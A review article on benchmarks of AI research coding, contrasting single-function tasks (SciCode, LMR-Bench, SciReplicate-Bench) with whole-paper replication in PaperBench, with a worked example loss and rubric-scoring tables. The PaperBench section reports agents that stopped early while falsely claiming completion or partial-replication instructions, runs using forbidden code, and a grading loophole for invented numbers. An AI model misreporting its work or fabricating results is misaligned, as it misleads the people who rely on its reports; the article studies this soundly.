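# Implementing One Method Versus Replicating a Whole Paper: What Benchmarks of AI Research Coding Show

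## What it means to implement one method and to replicate a whole paper

Benchmarks of AI research coding are fixed sets of programming problems from real research, with a fixed scoring method. Researchers use them to measure how much of the work behind a scientific paper an AI system can do. The problems vary widely in size. In SciCode and ResearchCodeBench, the system writes one missing piece of code at a time, and a program checks each piece. In PaperBench, the system gets a published machine learning paper, writes all the code for it, runs the experiments and tries to reproduce the results. Systems that could do this unaided might speed up machine learning research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes that prospect as both exciting and a reason for careful study.

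In a single-piece task, the system implements one function or method whose inputs and outputs are already fixed, while in whole-paper replication it does the whole job. The two differ in scope, meaning how much of the original work the system must do itself.

### The work behind one paper

An imaginary paper illustrates the difference. Its authors want a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) to find photographs of the same bird species. The network turns each photograph into a point, and photographs of one species should land close together. Training adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce a loss function, a formula that gives a single number for how bad the network's current output is. The authors propose a new loss function.

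Their loss works on triples: a reference photograph, another of the same species, and one of some other species. Let p be the distance from the reference to the same-species photograph and n the distance to the other-species photograph. The network does well on a triple when n exceeds p by at least a margin m, so each triple has a violation

v = max(0, p − n + m).

A common loss is the plain average of the violations. The new loss puts more weight on the worst triples. It multiplies each violation by that violation's share of the total and adds up the products:

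L = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ.

With m = 0.2, a triple with p = 0.5 and n = 0.6 has a violation of 0.1, and a triple with p = 0.7 and n = 0.6 has a violation of 0.3. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the loss is 0.25, while the plain average would be 0.2. In the paper's main table, networks trained with the new loss find the right species more often than networks trained with any of three older losses, on two public photo collections.

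Anyone replicating this paper starts by reading it and identifying its main claim. The formula is new, but the claim is the comparison in the main table, which they have to reproduce.

The paper also leaves out two details. When every triple already meets the margin, the total violation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The authors' code adds a tiny constant to avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention it. The second omission is worse. Training requires calculating how the loss changes with each violation, and the rebuilder has to choose whether to treat the weights in that calculation as fixed or as changing with the violations. Both choices match the printed formula and give a loss of 0.25 on the two triples above, but they could produce different networks. With fixed weights, training pushes both violations down, whereas with changing weights, the slope for the smaller violation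 is −0.125, so training pushes that violation up.

Real papers have gaps like these. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, list the usual ones: no access to the same training data, an incorrect or incomplete description of the model or training procedure, missing or faulty code, and incompletely defined metrics. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they built *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 recent papers. They could find how much computing each experiment needed directly in only 20 of the papers. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, treat the gaps as unavoidable because a paper is a lossy compression of the research behind it.

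The rebuilder also has to design the code. The loss function is perhaps ten lines, but it needs a surrounding program that loads photographs, picks triples, runs the network and measures accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain how to divide that program into files and functions. The rebuilder has to find the photographs, hold back the same species for testing as in the paper, and resolve conflicts between software libraries. Training takes hours on a graphics processor, which somebody has to plan for, and the first run may well crash for some mundane reason.

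The three older losses, the baselines, need the same treatment, because the paper claims that the new loss beats them. The imaginary paper is set in metric learning, a real field where such comparisons went badly wrong. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 study by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, who found that researchers had changed several other things along with the method they were testing, such as the network's layers and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers). This made the new methods' gains look larger than they were. Rerunning the original code would have returned the same inflated numbers, and only a fair rerun of the baselines exposes the problem. Finally, the rebuilder compares the new table with the printed one and decides how close the results must be to count as a match.

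### What each kind of task hands over

To make a single-piece task from the bird paper, a benchmark's designers would read the paper and pick the loss function as the piece that matters. They would describe it as a function that takes a list of p values, a list of n values and a margin, and returns one number. They would also write down the formula and the rule for a total of zero. The system would then fill in the body of the function. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. A docstring, a short note at the head of a function, specifies the inputs and outputs, and the designers can include or withhold a passage of scientific background.

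The designers then apply a unit test, an automatic check that runs code on given inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. For the two triples above, the known answer is 0.25, so code that took a plain average would return 0.2 and fail. The check takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. But both treatments of the weights pass a test of the loss value, even though the choice between them changes the training. The designers would have to test the slopes as well to detect the difference.

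Replicating a whole paper leaves far more for the agent to decide. In PaperBench, the agent gets the paper and an addendum of clarifications from its authors, but the rules forbid it from looking at the authors' code. For the bird paper, the addendum might specify how to handle the division by zero, but the agent would have to work out nearly everything else. Starace and colleagues estimate that the equivalent work would take a human expert at least several days.

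| Step in the bird paper | Single-piece task | Whole-paper replication |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Designers pick the passage and restate it | Agent reads the whole paper and works out which results matter |
| Unstated details | Designers settle them in the description | Agent settles most of them; the authors' clarifications cover some |
| Code design | Designers fix the function's inputs and outputs | Agent decides |
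| Data | Designers supply a few test inputs | Agent finds, downloads and splits the photographs |
| Training | None | Agent runs it and repairs what breaks |
| Baselines | None | Agent writes and trains all three |
| Comparison | Unit test compares outputs with known answers | Agent produces the table; a grader checks it against the paper |

A task with a small scope can still be hard. Tian and colleagues chose problems that require a lot of scientific knowledge, and a system that does not know the physics will fail to write even a ten-line function correctly. Conversely, an agent may fail to replicate a paper with a simple method, even if no line of the code is hard, because the work takes many steps and any of them can go wrong.

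### Models, agents and graders

A language model writes the code in all these tasks. It is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, including program code. A model alone can write the bird loss, since the whole answer fits in one reply. Training a network on photographs takes an agent, which is a model in a loop that can run commands, read the results and choose the next step. The prompts, tools and control loop around the model make up the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into five parts: the model, the opening prompt, the tools, the way of prompting the model at each step, and the handling of the growing history. All but the model are scaffold, so an agent's score is evidence about the combination of model and scaffold. To separate their effects, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues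 (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran one model, GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds and scored each combination separately.

Unit tests are hard to apply to a replication of the whole bird paper, because the agent writes its own program and the benchmark's designers do not know in advance which function to call. They can instead grade the submission with a rubric, which is a list or tree of weighted requirements. The rubric might require that the code weights each violation by its share of the total, that all three older losses ran on the same network, and that the new loss outperforms them on both collections. An agent that met only the first requirement would still earn partial credit.

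Someone has to check the submission against each of those requirements. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert can need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Many designers instead use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a submission meets each requirement. An LLM judge makes mistakes, so the designers also have to compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human graders.

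Results can also depend on contamination, the presence of a benchmark's answers or the original code in a model's training data. If the bird authors had put their code online early enough, a model might write the loss function from memory, including the tiny constant, and a pass would be a sign of recall. Tian and colleagues guard against this by taking most of their problems from scripts that scientists keep for internal use and seldom publish. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the risk is lower for papers whose authors released no code.

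Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested directly whether agents had already seen the published studies. They gave agents anonymised code and data from each study and had them guess its title, authors, journal and year. An agent that guesses correctly has probably seen the study before, but Alizadeh and colleagues concede that an agent that cannot identify it may still have seen parts of it in training.

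### From the authors' code to the paper alone

Kim and colleagues distinguish reproduction, which means getting the same results by running existing code, from replication, which means getting them by writing and running new code. Other researchers define the words differently, and some have changed their definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other groups have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two words in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Under the new definitions, a result is "reproduced" when an independent group gets it with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" when the group develops its materials independently.

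The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) has a stricter definition of replication, which requires each study to collect its own data. By that standard, rebuilding the bird paper on the same two collections of photographs would not count. Pineau and colleagues would call it "robust" work because it applies a different analysis to the same data. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, uses "independent reproducibility" to mean getting a paper's results without the authors' code, and he avoided looking at that code even where it existed. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) avoids choosing between the verbs by using a scheme from Gundersen and colleagues that sorts studies by what the authors share: a description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all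 three.

AI benchmarks add to the confusion over these terms. Salunkhe and colleagues use "reproduce" even where the agent must write all the code. PaperBench also uses "reproduction" for a step after the agent has finished, when the designers rerun its submission on a clean machine. The materials an agent receives at the start are a better guide to its task than the verb in the benchmark's title.

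Benchmarks can reduce that starting material in small steps. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) has three levels, all of which include the authors' code. At the easiest, the agent sees the output as if the code had already run. At the middle level, it gets a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the software environment, and has to run the code. At the hardest, its only guidance is a README file, a short guide to the code. Kim and colleagues start from working code and blank out between one and five functions, which the agent must write back before it runs the experiment. In the bird paper, one blank could be the loss function, and five might also include the code that picks triples and measures accuracy. ResearchCodeBench also removes parts of a reference implementation, and it grades with unit tests. In the widest tasks, the agent has the paper but no code from its authors.

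Papers already span much of this range before a benchmark designer changes anything. Salunkhe and colleagues sort papers by what was released with them. Run papers come with code, data and weights (the numbers inside the trained network). Retrain papers lack the weights, so the agent must train the network. Reimplement papers lack the code. Of the 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference that their automatic classifier could verify, 33% were Run papers, 44% Retrain and 13% Reimplement. The rest had blocked materials or no experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues object to benchmarks that keep only papers with public, working code, because results on those papers provide no evidence about the others.

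Falck and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easy a task is to grade and how faithfully it measures replication. In the tasks that are easiest to grade, the agent only scores a finished reproduction. Next come tasks that supply the authors' code to run, then tasks with parts of the code missing, and then tasks that supply only the paper and rely on a judge for grading. The bird paper shows why this trade-off exists. When designers fix the inputs and outputs of the loss function, they gain something definite to test but remove a decision that a real replicator would have had to make.

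I would call this a tendency, though, because a task's scope does not determine how it is graded. According to Falck and colleagues, some benchmarks with missing code use unit tests, some measure similarity to the original code, and some use a judge. Kim and colleagues instead compare the experiment's numerical results with those from the original code.

This raises the questions of what narrowing a task changes and when two scores can be compared. An agent that fails on the whole bird paper may be unable to write the loss function, or it may write the function perfectly and fail on the data, the training or the baselines. A single score for the whole job doesn't show which happened. Comparing scores is also difficult. If one system gets 60% on single pieces and another gets 30% on whole papers, the 60% might be a share of functions that passed their tests and the 30% a weighted share of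 rubric requirements, on different papers and with different scaffolds. The 30-point gap would then have no clear meaning, since it could be attributed to scope only if everything else were held fixed.

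## SciCode and ResearchCodeBench, tests of single pieces of research code

In SciCode, a system gets a description of a scientific problem and writes a short series of functions to solve it. In ResearchCodeBench, it fills gaps in a working machine learning program. LMR-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench, two smaller benchmarks from 2025, use the same approach as ResearchCodeBench, and experiments on them help explain why systems fail.

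### One SciCode problem

Tian and colleagues had scientists turn code from their own research into 80 main problems and split these into 338 subproblems. The median main problem has three subproblems and the longest has 15. Fifteen main problems are for development, and the other 65, with 288 subproblems, form the test set. Almost half of the main problems come from physics, and the rest come from mathematics, materials science, chemistry and biology.

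One of the main problems uses the Haldane model, a 1988 model of electrons on a honeycomb lattice that contributed to the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics. Electrons hop to neighbouring sites with strength t₁ and to the next-nearest sites with strength t₂. The longer hops also shift the electron's wave by an angle φ, and m sets the energy difference between the two kinds of site. These values determine the Chern number, an integer that governs how current flows at right angles to a voltage. The task is to compute the Chern number over a grid of values of φ and m/t₂.

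The scientists split this into three functions and fixed the inputs and outputs of each.

| Function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `calc_hamiltonian` | The electron's wavevector (its momentum), the lattice spacing, t₁, t₂, φ, m | A 2 × 2 matrix describing the electron's energy |
| `compute_chern_number` | A grid size, the lattice spacing, t₁, t₂, φ, m | One number, close to an integer |
| `compute_chern_number_grid` | A grid size, the lattice spacing, t₁, t₂, and the number of grid points N | An N × N array of Chern numbers, with the values of m/t₂ and φ used |

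The system has to supply the physics inside the functions. For the first, it needs the formula for the matrix. The term that matters most for the final answer is

d₃ = m − 2t₂ sin φ · Σ sin(k·bᵢ),

where k is the wavevector and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are steps to next-nearest sites. For the second function it needs a numerical method, such as one that Fukui, Hatsugai and Suzuki published in 2005. Their method divides the range of k into small squares, measures how far the phase of the electron's quantum state twists around the edge of each square, adds up the twists and divides by 2π. The third function only repeats the second over the grid.

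Algebra gives the answer that correct code should return. At two values of k, the terms containing t₁ vanish, and d₃ equals m + 3√3 t₂ sin φ at one and m − 3√3 t₂ sin φ at the other. The Chern number is 1 or −1 when these two values of d₃ have opposite signs, which happens when |m/t₂| is less than 3√3 |sin φ|. Otherwise it is 0.

SciCode checks the code with numerical tests and domain tests. Numerical tests are unit tests whose answers come from the scientists' own solution. Domain tests check for results that specialists expect. For the Haldane model, the Chern number at m = 0 should be 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ. The map should also look the same for any value of t₁, because t₁ does not appear in the condition above.

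If a system leaves out the factor of 2 in d₃, the limit on |m/t₂| at φ = π/2 falls from about 5.2 to about 2.6, so at m/t₂ = 4 the code returns 0 instead of the correct 1. The code still returns the right answer at m = 0, so a domain test at that point alone would pass it. A numerical test on the first function would almost certainly catch the mistake, because the matrix itself is wrong.

Tian and colleagues put each problem through three rounds of checks. At least two scientists from the same field reviewed the question, the solution and the domain tests. A scientist from another field then checked that the description was clear and contained enough information to solve the problem. Finally, GPT-4 attempted the problem, and the scientists checked its code for wrong answers that had passed the tests. Most problems were too hard for even the best models of the time, so the scientists often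 simplified them or added background.

### The settings and the first scores

For each step, the prompt contains the code from earlier steps, a description of that step, the header of the function to write and a list of permitted libraries. The model gets one attempt. The evaluator then makes three choices.

One choice is whether to include the scientific background. For the Haldane problem, the background is about a page of formulas, including the full matrix and the 2005 method for the Chern number. Without it, the model has to know or derive the physics, and the prompt tells it to write down the relevant science before the code. With the background, the test mostly measures whether the model can turn formulas into a working program.

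The evaluator can also fill the earlier steps with either the scientists' own solutions, which SciCode calls gold solutions, or the model's code. If the model dropped the factor of 2 in the first function, a correct second function would still return wrong Chern numbers when it relied on the model's first function, but would pass with the gold version.

The evaluator also chooses whether to score subproblems or main problems. Subproblem accuracy is the share of individual functions that pass. A main problem counts as solved only when every subproblem is correct and the combined solution also works, so the same code scores much lower on main problems than on subproblems.

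Tian and colleagues call the combination of no background and model-generated earlier steps the standard setup, because it is the closest to how a scientist would use a model. Their first results, from 2024, are now history:

| Model | Subproblems, standard setup | Main problems, standard setup | Subproblems, with background | Main problems, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 12.3% |
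| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 1.5% | 35.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 1.5% | 33.7% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.2% | 3.1% | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.6% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Each of the 65 main problems is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three in the standard setup and GPT-4o solved one. That difference is too small to rank them. The subproblem scores are steadier because they cover 288 functions, and the two models scored nearly the same on them.

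Background text helped every model. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight main problems instead of three, and GPT-4o solved six instead of one. This is good evidence that missing scientific knowledge caused some of the failures. But the two best models still got almost two-thirds of the subproblems wrong even when given the formulas, so much of the difficulty lay in writing the code, or in the tests.

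Gold solutions to earlier steps also helped. When Tian and colleagues tested three models without background text, accuracy generally rose with the number of gold solutions in the prompt, apart from a dip at seven. It fell again beyond nine, possibly because the models had trouble with long prompts. The results for large numbers of gold solutions are weak evidence, though, because half of the main problems have three steps or fewer and only a few have a tenth step.

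The conference version of the paper, which Tian and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, reports a higher best score in the standard setup. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), solved five of the 65 main problems (7.7%). SciCode's public leaderboard lists the same model as solving 28.5% of subproblems.

### SciCode scores since 2024

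The most detailed later results for main problems come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that reruns agent benchmarks under common conditions. HAL tested models from 2025 on the 65 test problems from Tian and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the highest accuracy at 9.23%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 7.69% and GPT-5 at 6.15%. The leaderboard labels these figures only as "accuracy", but they are almost certainly shares of main problems, because they equal six, five and four problems out of 65.

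The scaffold made as much difference as the model. HAL has three entries for o3 at the same reasoning setting, which scored 9.23%, 4.62% and 3.08%, and three for o4-mini at its low setting, which scored 9.23%, 6.15% and 4.62%. The 9.23% entries cost $111.11 for o3 and $1.74 for o4-mini. Nearly all of these are single runs, so some of the spread may be luck. HAL's team has stopped adding new models, and the newest entry is from October 2025, so the leaderboard is no guide to the systems of 2026.

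On these figures, the best main-problem score rose by only one problem between o1-preview in 2024 and o3 in 2025. The tests may be part of the reason. Going by the title given in Situational Intelligence's summary, *SciCode-Verified* (2026) claims that defects in the benchmark led people to underestimate models' scientific coding ability. All-or-nothing scoring would magnify the effect of such defects on the main-problem score. If one test in a 10-step problem has a wrong expected answer, no correct program can solve that main problem, but the subproblem score loses only one function. Contamination would instead raise scores. The original scripts were mostly private, but Tian and colleagues put the benchmark's data and code online, so models trained since 2024 may have seen some of the problems.

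Most current SciCode scores give the share of subproblems whose code passes the tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts these scores using figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs SciCode itself and publishes one score for each model configuration. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, SciCode was still one of the ten evaluations in version 4.3 of the company's Intelligence Index, the version in use in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on that index at its strongest setting and Claude Opus 5 scored 51, but those are composites of all ten evaluations, not SciCode results. A subproblem score on Epoch AI's chart also doesn't show progress over HAL's 9.23%, because the two count different things.

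Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, also runs the benchmark and gives models the background text. In an update to its *About SciCode* from after August 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the highest score, while on HAL, GPT-5 was behind o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1. The rankings can differ because only Berkeley Lab's setup gives models the formulas. Its results also depend on practical matters such as whether a model responds in time. Grok 4 failed to finish four of the problem sets after two hours of retries.

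### Filling gaps in machine learning code

ResearchCodeBench covers machine learning rather than the natural sciences and, according to Falck and colleagues, masks parts of a reference implementation. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, that the benchmark has 212 tasks from machine learning papers and that the best score was 37.3%, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model dates from 2025, so the score is historical, like the first SciCode scores.

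Almost everything a model needs for a SciCode problem is in the prompt or in its own knowledge of science. To write the missing function in a masked program, it may also have to find a constant in one file and a helper function in another.

*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the same design on a smaller scale and contains 28 tasks from 23 papers on language processing. For each paper, the twelve researchers who prepared the tasks got the official code running, chose an algorithm and found the lines that implement it. If those lines were not already a function, they rewrote them as one. They deleted the body of the function, left notes on its purpose, inputs, outputs and dependencies, and wrote about three test cases. A system solves a task only if its code passes all of them. Some outputs have no single right value, so the checks have tolerances. For tasks about prompts, a system's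 text passes if it is close enough in meaning to the reference text on an automatic similarity measure.

Yan and colleagues tried three OpenAI models in two ways. In the first, they put the text of the paper, the file with the gap and the related code from other files into a single prompt. In the second, they gave an agent called OpenHands a folder with the paper and the whole program, and told it which function to write. The agent did worse with every model:

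| Model | Single prompt | OpenHands agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.9% | 32.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.9% | 35.7% |

With 28 tasks, these gaps amount to four, three and two tasks, so they are suggestive at best. They do fit the kinds of errors the agent made. Yan and colleagues attributed 43.1% of the errors to an incomplete grasp of the problem, 27.6% to fragile code and 13.8% to failures to find or use code in other files. In the single-prompt setting, the researchers had already found the related code. The agent also sometimes garbled formulas when it extracted them from the PDF.

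*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks from 36 language processing papers published in 2024. Xiang, Yan and colleagues chose a recent year to reduce contamination, though newer models may well have seen those papers since. Each task comes with the passage of the paper that describes the algorithm, the function's inputs and outputs, the rest of the paper, the papers it cites and the surrounding program. A function counts as correct only if it passes all ten test cases.

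Xiang and colleagues built their own scaffold with two parts. One searches the paper and its references. The other searches the program and the web, and can run code. They switched the parts on and off to see what each contributed. The figures below are the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Description and inputs/outputs only | Plus paper search | Plus code tools | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
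| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 5% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 2% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| o3-mini (high) | 7% | 7% | 16% | 16% |

Nearly all the gain came from the code tools. Paper search alone made no clear difference, perhaps because the prompt already included the most important passage. Without the code tools, about 80% of the functions had what Xiang and colleagues class as syntax errors. With both sets of tools, the rate fell to 24.9%, and most of the remaining errors came from misusing other parts of the program.

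In LMR-Bench, by contrast, the agent lowered scores. The results probably differ because the two studies gave the model without an agent different information. Yan and colleagues put the related code into the single prompt, so the agent had to find code that the plain model already had. In the simplest condition of Xiang and colleagues, the model saw none of the program, so any way of searching it was a large advantage. Both results suggest that a system needs to see the code its function depends on, and that comparing scores with and without an agent means little unless one knows what the prompt contained.

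Xiang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models understood the algorithms that they failed to implement. They had each model mark the steps in its code with comments. They built a graph in which each comment is a point and an arrow connects two points when one step uses a result from the other. The score is the share of the reference program's graph that the model's graph matches, with more weight on more complex steps. The models averaged 0.731 out of 1 with no tools, even though almost none of their code passed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can follow the logic but struggle with the implementation. That is plausible, but GPT-4o decided which comments matched, and a model can write a correct comment above incorrect code.

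Missing or inconsistent details in the papers caused some of the failures. Xiang and colleagues compared each paper's description with its code, listed these problems, and gave the list to three models. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%, while GPT-4o mini gained five points and o3-mini, at its low setting, gained four. The missing details included settings such as the batch size, safeguards such as handling division by zero, common design choices such as how to split the data, and programming techniques such as when to stop training early. The imaginary bird paper's unstated constant is an example of a missing safeguard. SciCode should have less of this problem, because a scientist from outside the field checked every description for gaps.

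### What a passing test establishes

The main strength of these benchmarks is that they show where a failure happened. If a system passes the first function of the Haldane problem and fails the second with the gold code in place, it can write the matrix but not the calculation of the Chern number. If it then passes when given the background text, it probably didn't know the method. A researcher can make this diagnosis in minutes. Unit tests also accept an unusual solution if its outputs are right, because they don't check style.

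LMR-Bench shows how much this last property matters. Yan and colleagues ran tests on each function and also had an LLM judge compare it with the reference code. For GPT-4.1 with a single prompt, 42.9% of functions passed the tests, while the judge rated 7.1% completely correct and human graders rated 32.1% completely correct. Across the benchmark, the judge and the humans agreed 62.5% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements the humans accepted code that the judge rejected. Yan and colleagues think the judge gave too much weight to similarity with the reference, and that the humans were sometimes too generous to plausible code with wrong outputs. The tests are therefore probably the best of the three measures of whether the code works, though with about three cases per task they can miss errors on other inputs.

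Tests can also reject good code. Xiang and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, a standard loss function that a programmer can either call from a library or write from scratch. Both versions are valid, but small numerical differences between them may change the final output. Because of such differences, and because a benchmark's own answers may be wrong, a failed test is slightly weaker evidence of bad code than it seems.

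The other limits come from what the designers did before the system started. The scientists who built SciCode chose problems for their scientific content and left out much of the routine data handling that research also involves. Yan and colleagues accepted only papers with clear explanations and working official code. In both gap-filling benchmarks from 2025, researchers rewrote code where necessary to put the algorithm in one function, whereas a replicator would have to decide alone how to organize the code. There is also evidence that a system can sometimes write a missing function from the surrounding code without the paper, and passing in that way shows little about whether it can read research.

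Across their survey, Kong and colleagues find that AI systems do best on structured tasks with an external check and much worse on open-ended research. Single-piece tasks are structured and externally checked by design, so they sample the kind of work AI systems already do best. Xiang and colleagues also removed all randomness from the programs, so that a correct function gives the same output every time. This makes the tests fair, but training a network normally involves random choices, and two runs of the same code can end with different accuracies. A replicator who gets 71% where the paper has 73% has to judge whether the gap is due to chance or a mistake, and none of these benchmarks tests that judgement.

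## PaperBench, a test of replicating whole papers

PaperBench tests nearly everything that a single-piece task leaves out. Starace and colleagues released it through OpenAI in April 2025 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### The papers, the rules and the rerun

The 20 papers were all Spotlight or Oral papers at the previous year's ICML, which are the ones the organisers single out for attention. They cover 12 topics, including language models, robustness and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the candidates. They removed papers that lacked a substantial experiment, needed several computers working together, relied on closed models such as GPT-4, needed people to collect or label data, or gave too little detail for anyone to rebuild the work. They then read the remaining papers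 and wrote to 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help. An agent would probably do worse on a typical paper, since these 20 had unusually clear descriptions and cooperative authors.

The agent works in an isolated software environment with internet access and one A10 graphics processor, a mid-range data-centre chip. It gets the paper, the instructions and the addendum, which gives clarifications and marks some parts of the paper as out of scope. It also gets access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, because some papers need them. Starace and colleagues withheld the rubric so that agents would have to work out from the paper which results matter.

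The agent may browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist of sites, including the paper's original code and any other replication. A simple program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person reviews each match. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of their 646 runs had used forbidden material, and they set those scores to zero. This search can't detect code that a model remembers from its training data.

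The agent hands in a folder of code with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which must run every experiment and produce every result. For the imaginary bird paper, it would have to download the photographs, train networks with the new loss and the three older ones, and write out the table of accuracies. The evaluators copy the folder to a clean machine with the same kind of graphics processor and run the script there.

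Only results that appear during this rerun count, so an agent earns no credit for typing the paper's numbers into a results file. A script that prints invented numbers might still earn credit, because the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in the grading.

### From 8,316 verdicts to one score

Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's rubric with one of that paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. A rubric is a tree with a single requirement at the top, that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. This requirement splits into broad parts of the work, which split into smaller parts until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves.

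A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Every other point in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

S = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the score of each part and wᵢ is its weight. The designers set the weights by importance, not difficulty. The score at the top of the tree is the paper's replication score.

A small rubric for the bird paper, with the verdicts on an imaginary attempt, might look like this:

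| Part of the work (weight) | Requirement (weight) | Type | Met? | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loss (2) | Code multiplies each violation by its share of the total (3) | Code development | Yes | 37.5% |
| New loss (2) | Code returns zero when the total violation is zero (1) | Code development | No | 12.5% |
| Older losses (1) | Code implements all three (1) | Code development | Yes | 12.5% |
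| Older losses (1) | Script trains all three on the same network (1) | Execution | No | 12.5% |
| Main comparison (1) | Script trains the new loss on both photo collections (1) | Execution | Yes | 6.25% |
| Main comparison (1) | New loss beats all three on both collections (3) | Result match | No | 18.75% |

The new loss has a weight of 2 out of 4, so it is worth half the score. Its first requirement has 3 out of 4 of the weight within that half, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the score. The attempt scores 37.5 + 12.5 + 6.25 = 56.25%, although it did not reproduce the paper's main claim.

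PaperBench defines the three requirement types in the table. For code development requirements, the judge reads the source code to decide whether it looks correct. For execution requirements, the judge reads the code and the log of the rerun to decide whether the script ran a particular experiment. For result match requirements, the judge reads the log and the output files to decide whether the rerun supports a particular finding in the paper. A submission without a `reproduce.sh` gets zero on all execution and result match requirements.

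Starace and colleagues included code and execution requirements in the rubrics so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. A rubric could consist only of result match requirements, since a submission that matches all the results has by definition replicated the paper. Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and only 566 results.

These totals don't show how much each type contributes to the headline score, because leaves have different weights and the rubrics vary widely in size. The longest rubric, for a paper on training networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves, 1,815 of them about execution, while the shortest has 69. The headline score is the plain average of the 20 replication scores, so a leaf in the shortest rubric counts on average about 28 times as much as one in the longest.

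In PaperBench's first results, GPT-4o scored 7.7% on code requirements, almost nothing on the other two types and 4.1% overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.0% on code, zero on the other two and 3.2% overall. These scores suggest that code carries roughly half to two-thirds of the weight, so an agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it could score more than 50%.

An LLM judge grades each leaf separately. Its prompt contains the paper, the addendum, the requirement and the submission's files. If the files don't all fit, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ones. It writes down what it expects to find, compares that with the submission and decides whether the requirement is met. On attempts at five papers that people had already graded, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 as the judge, compared with 0.49 for random guessing (F1 counts both wrong passes and wrong failures,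 and its maximum is 1). Its score was lowest on code requirements, at 0.72, and those carry the most weight. Grading one submission cost about $66. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need 12 hours, at a cost of about $1,200.

### The first scores and the effect of the scaffold

Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each paper, with a 12-hour limit per run. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, is a simple loop in which the model can run commands and Python code, browse the web, read long files in pieces, and end the task when it considers the work complete.

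PaperBench reports, based on the agents' logs, that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. Many justified stopping by claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. None of the agents planned well for the time they had.

Starace and colleagues then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which has no way to end the task early. At every turn, it also tells the model to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. They tried it with three of the models. All these scores date from early 2025, so they are history:

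| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not run |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not run |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not run |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

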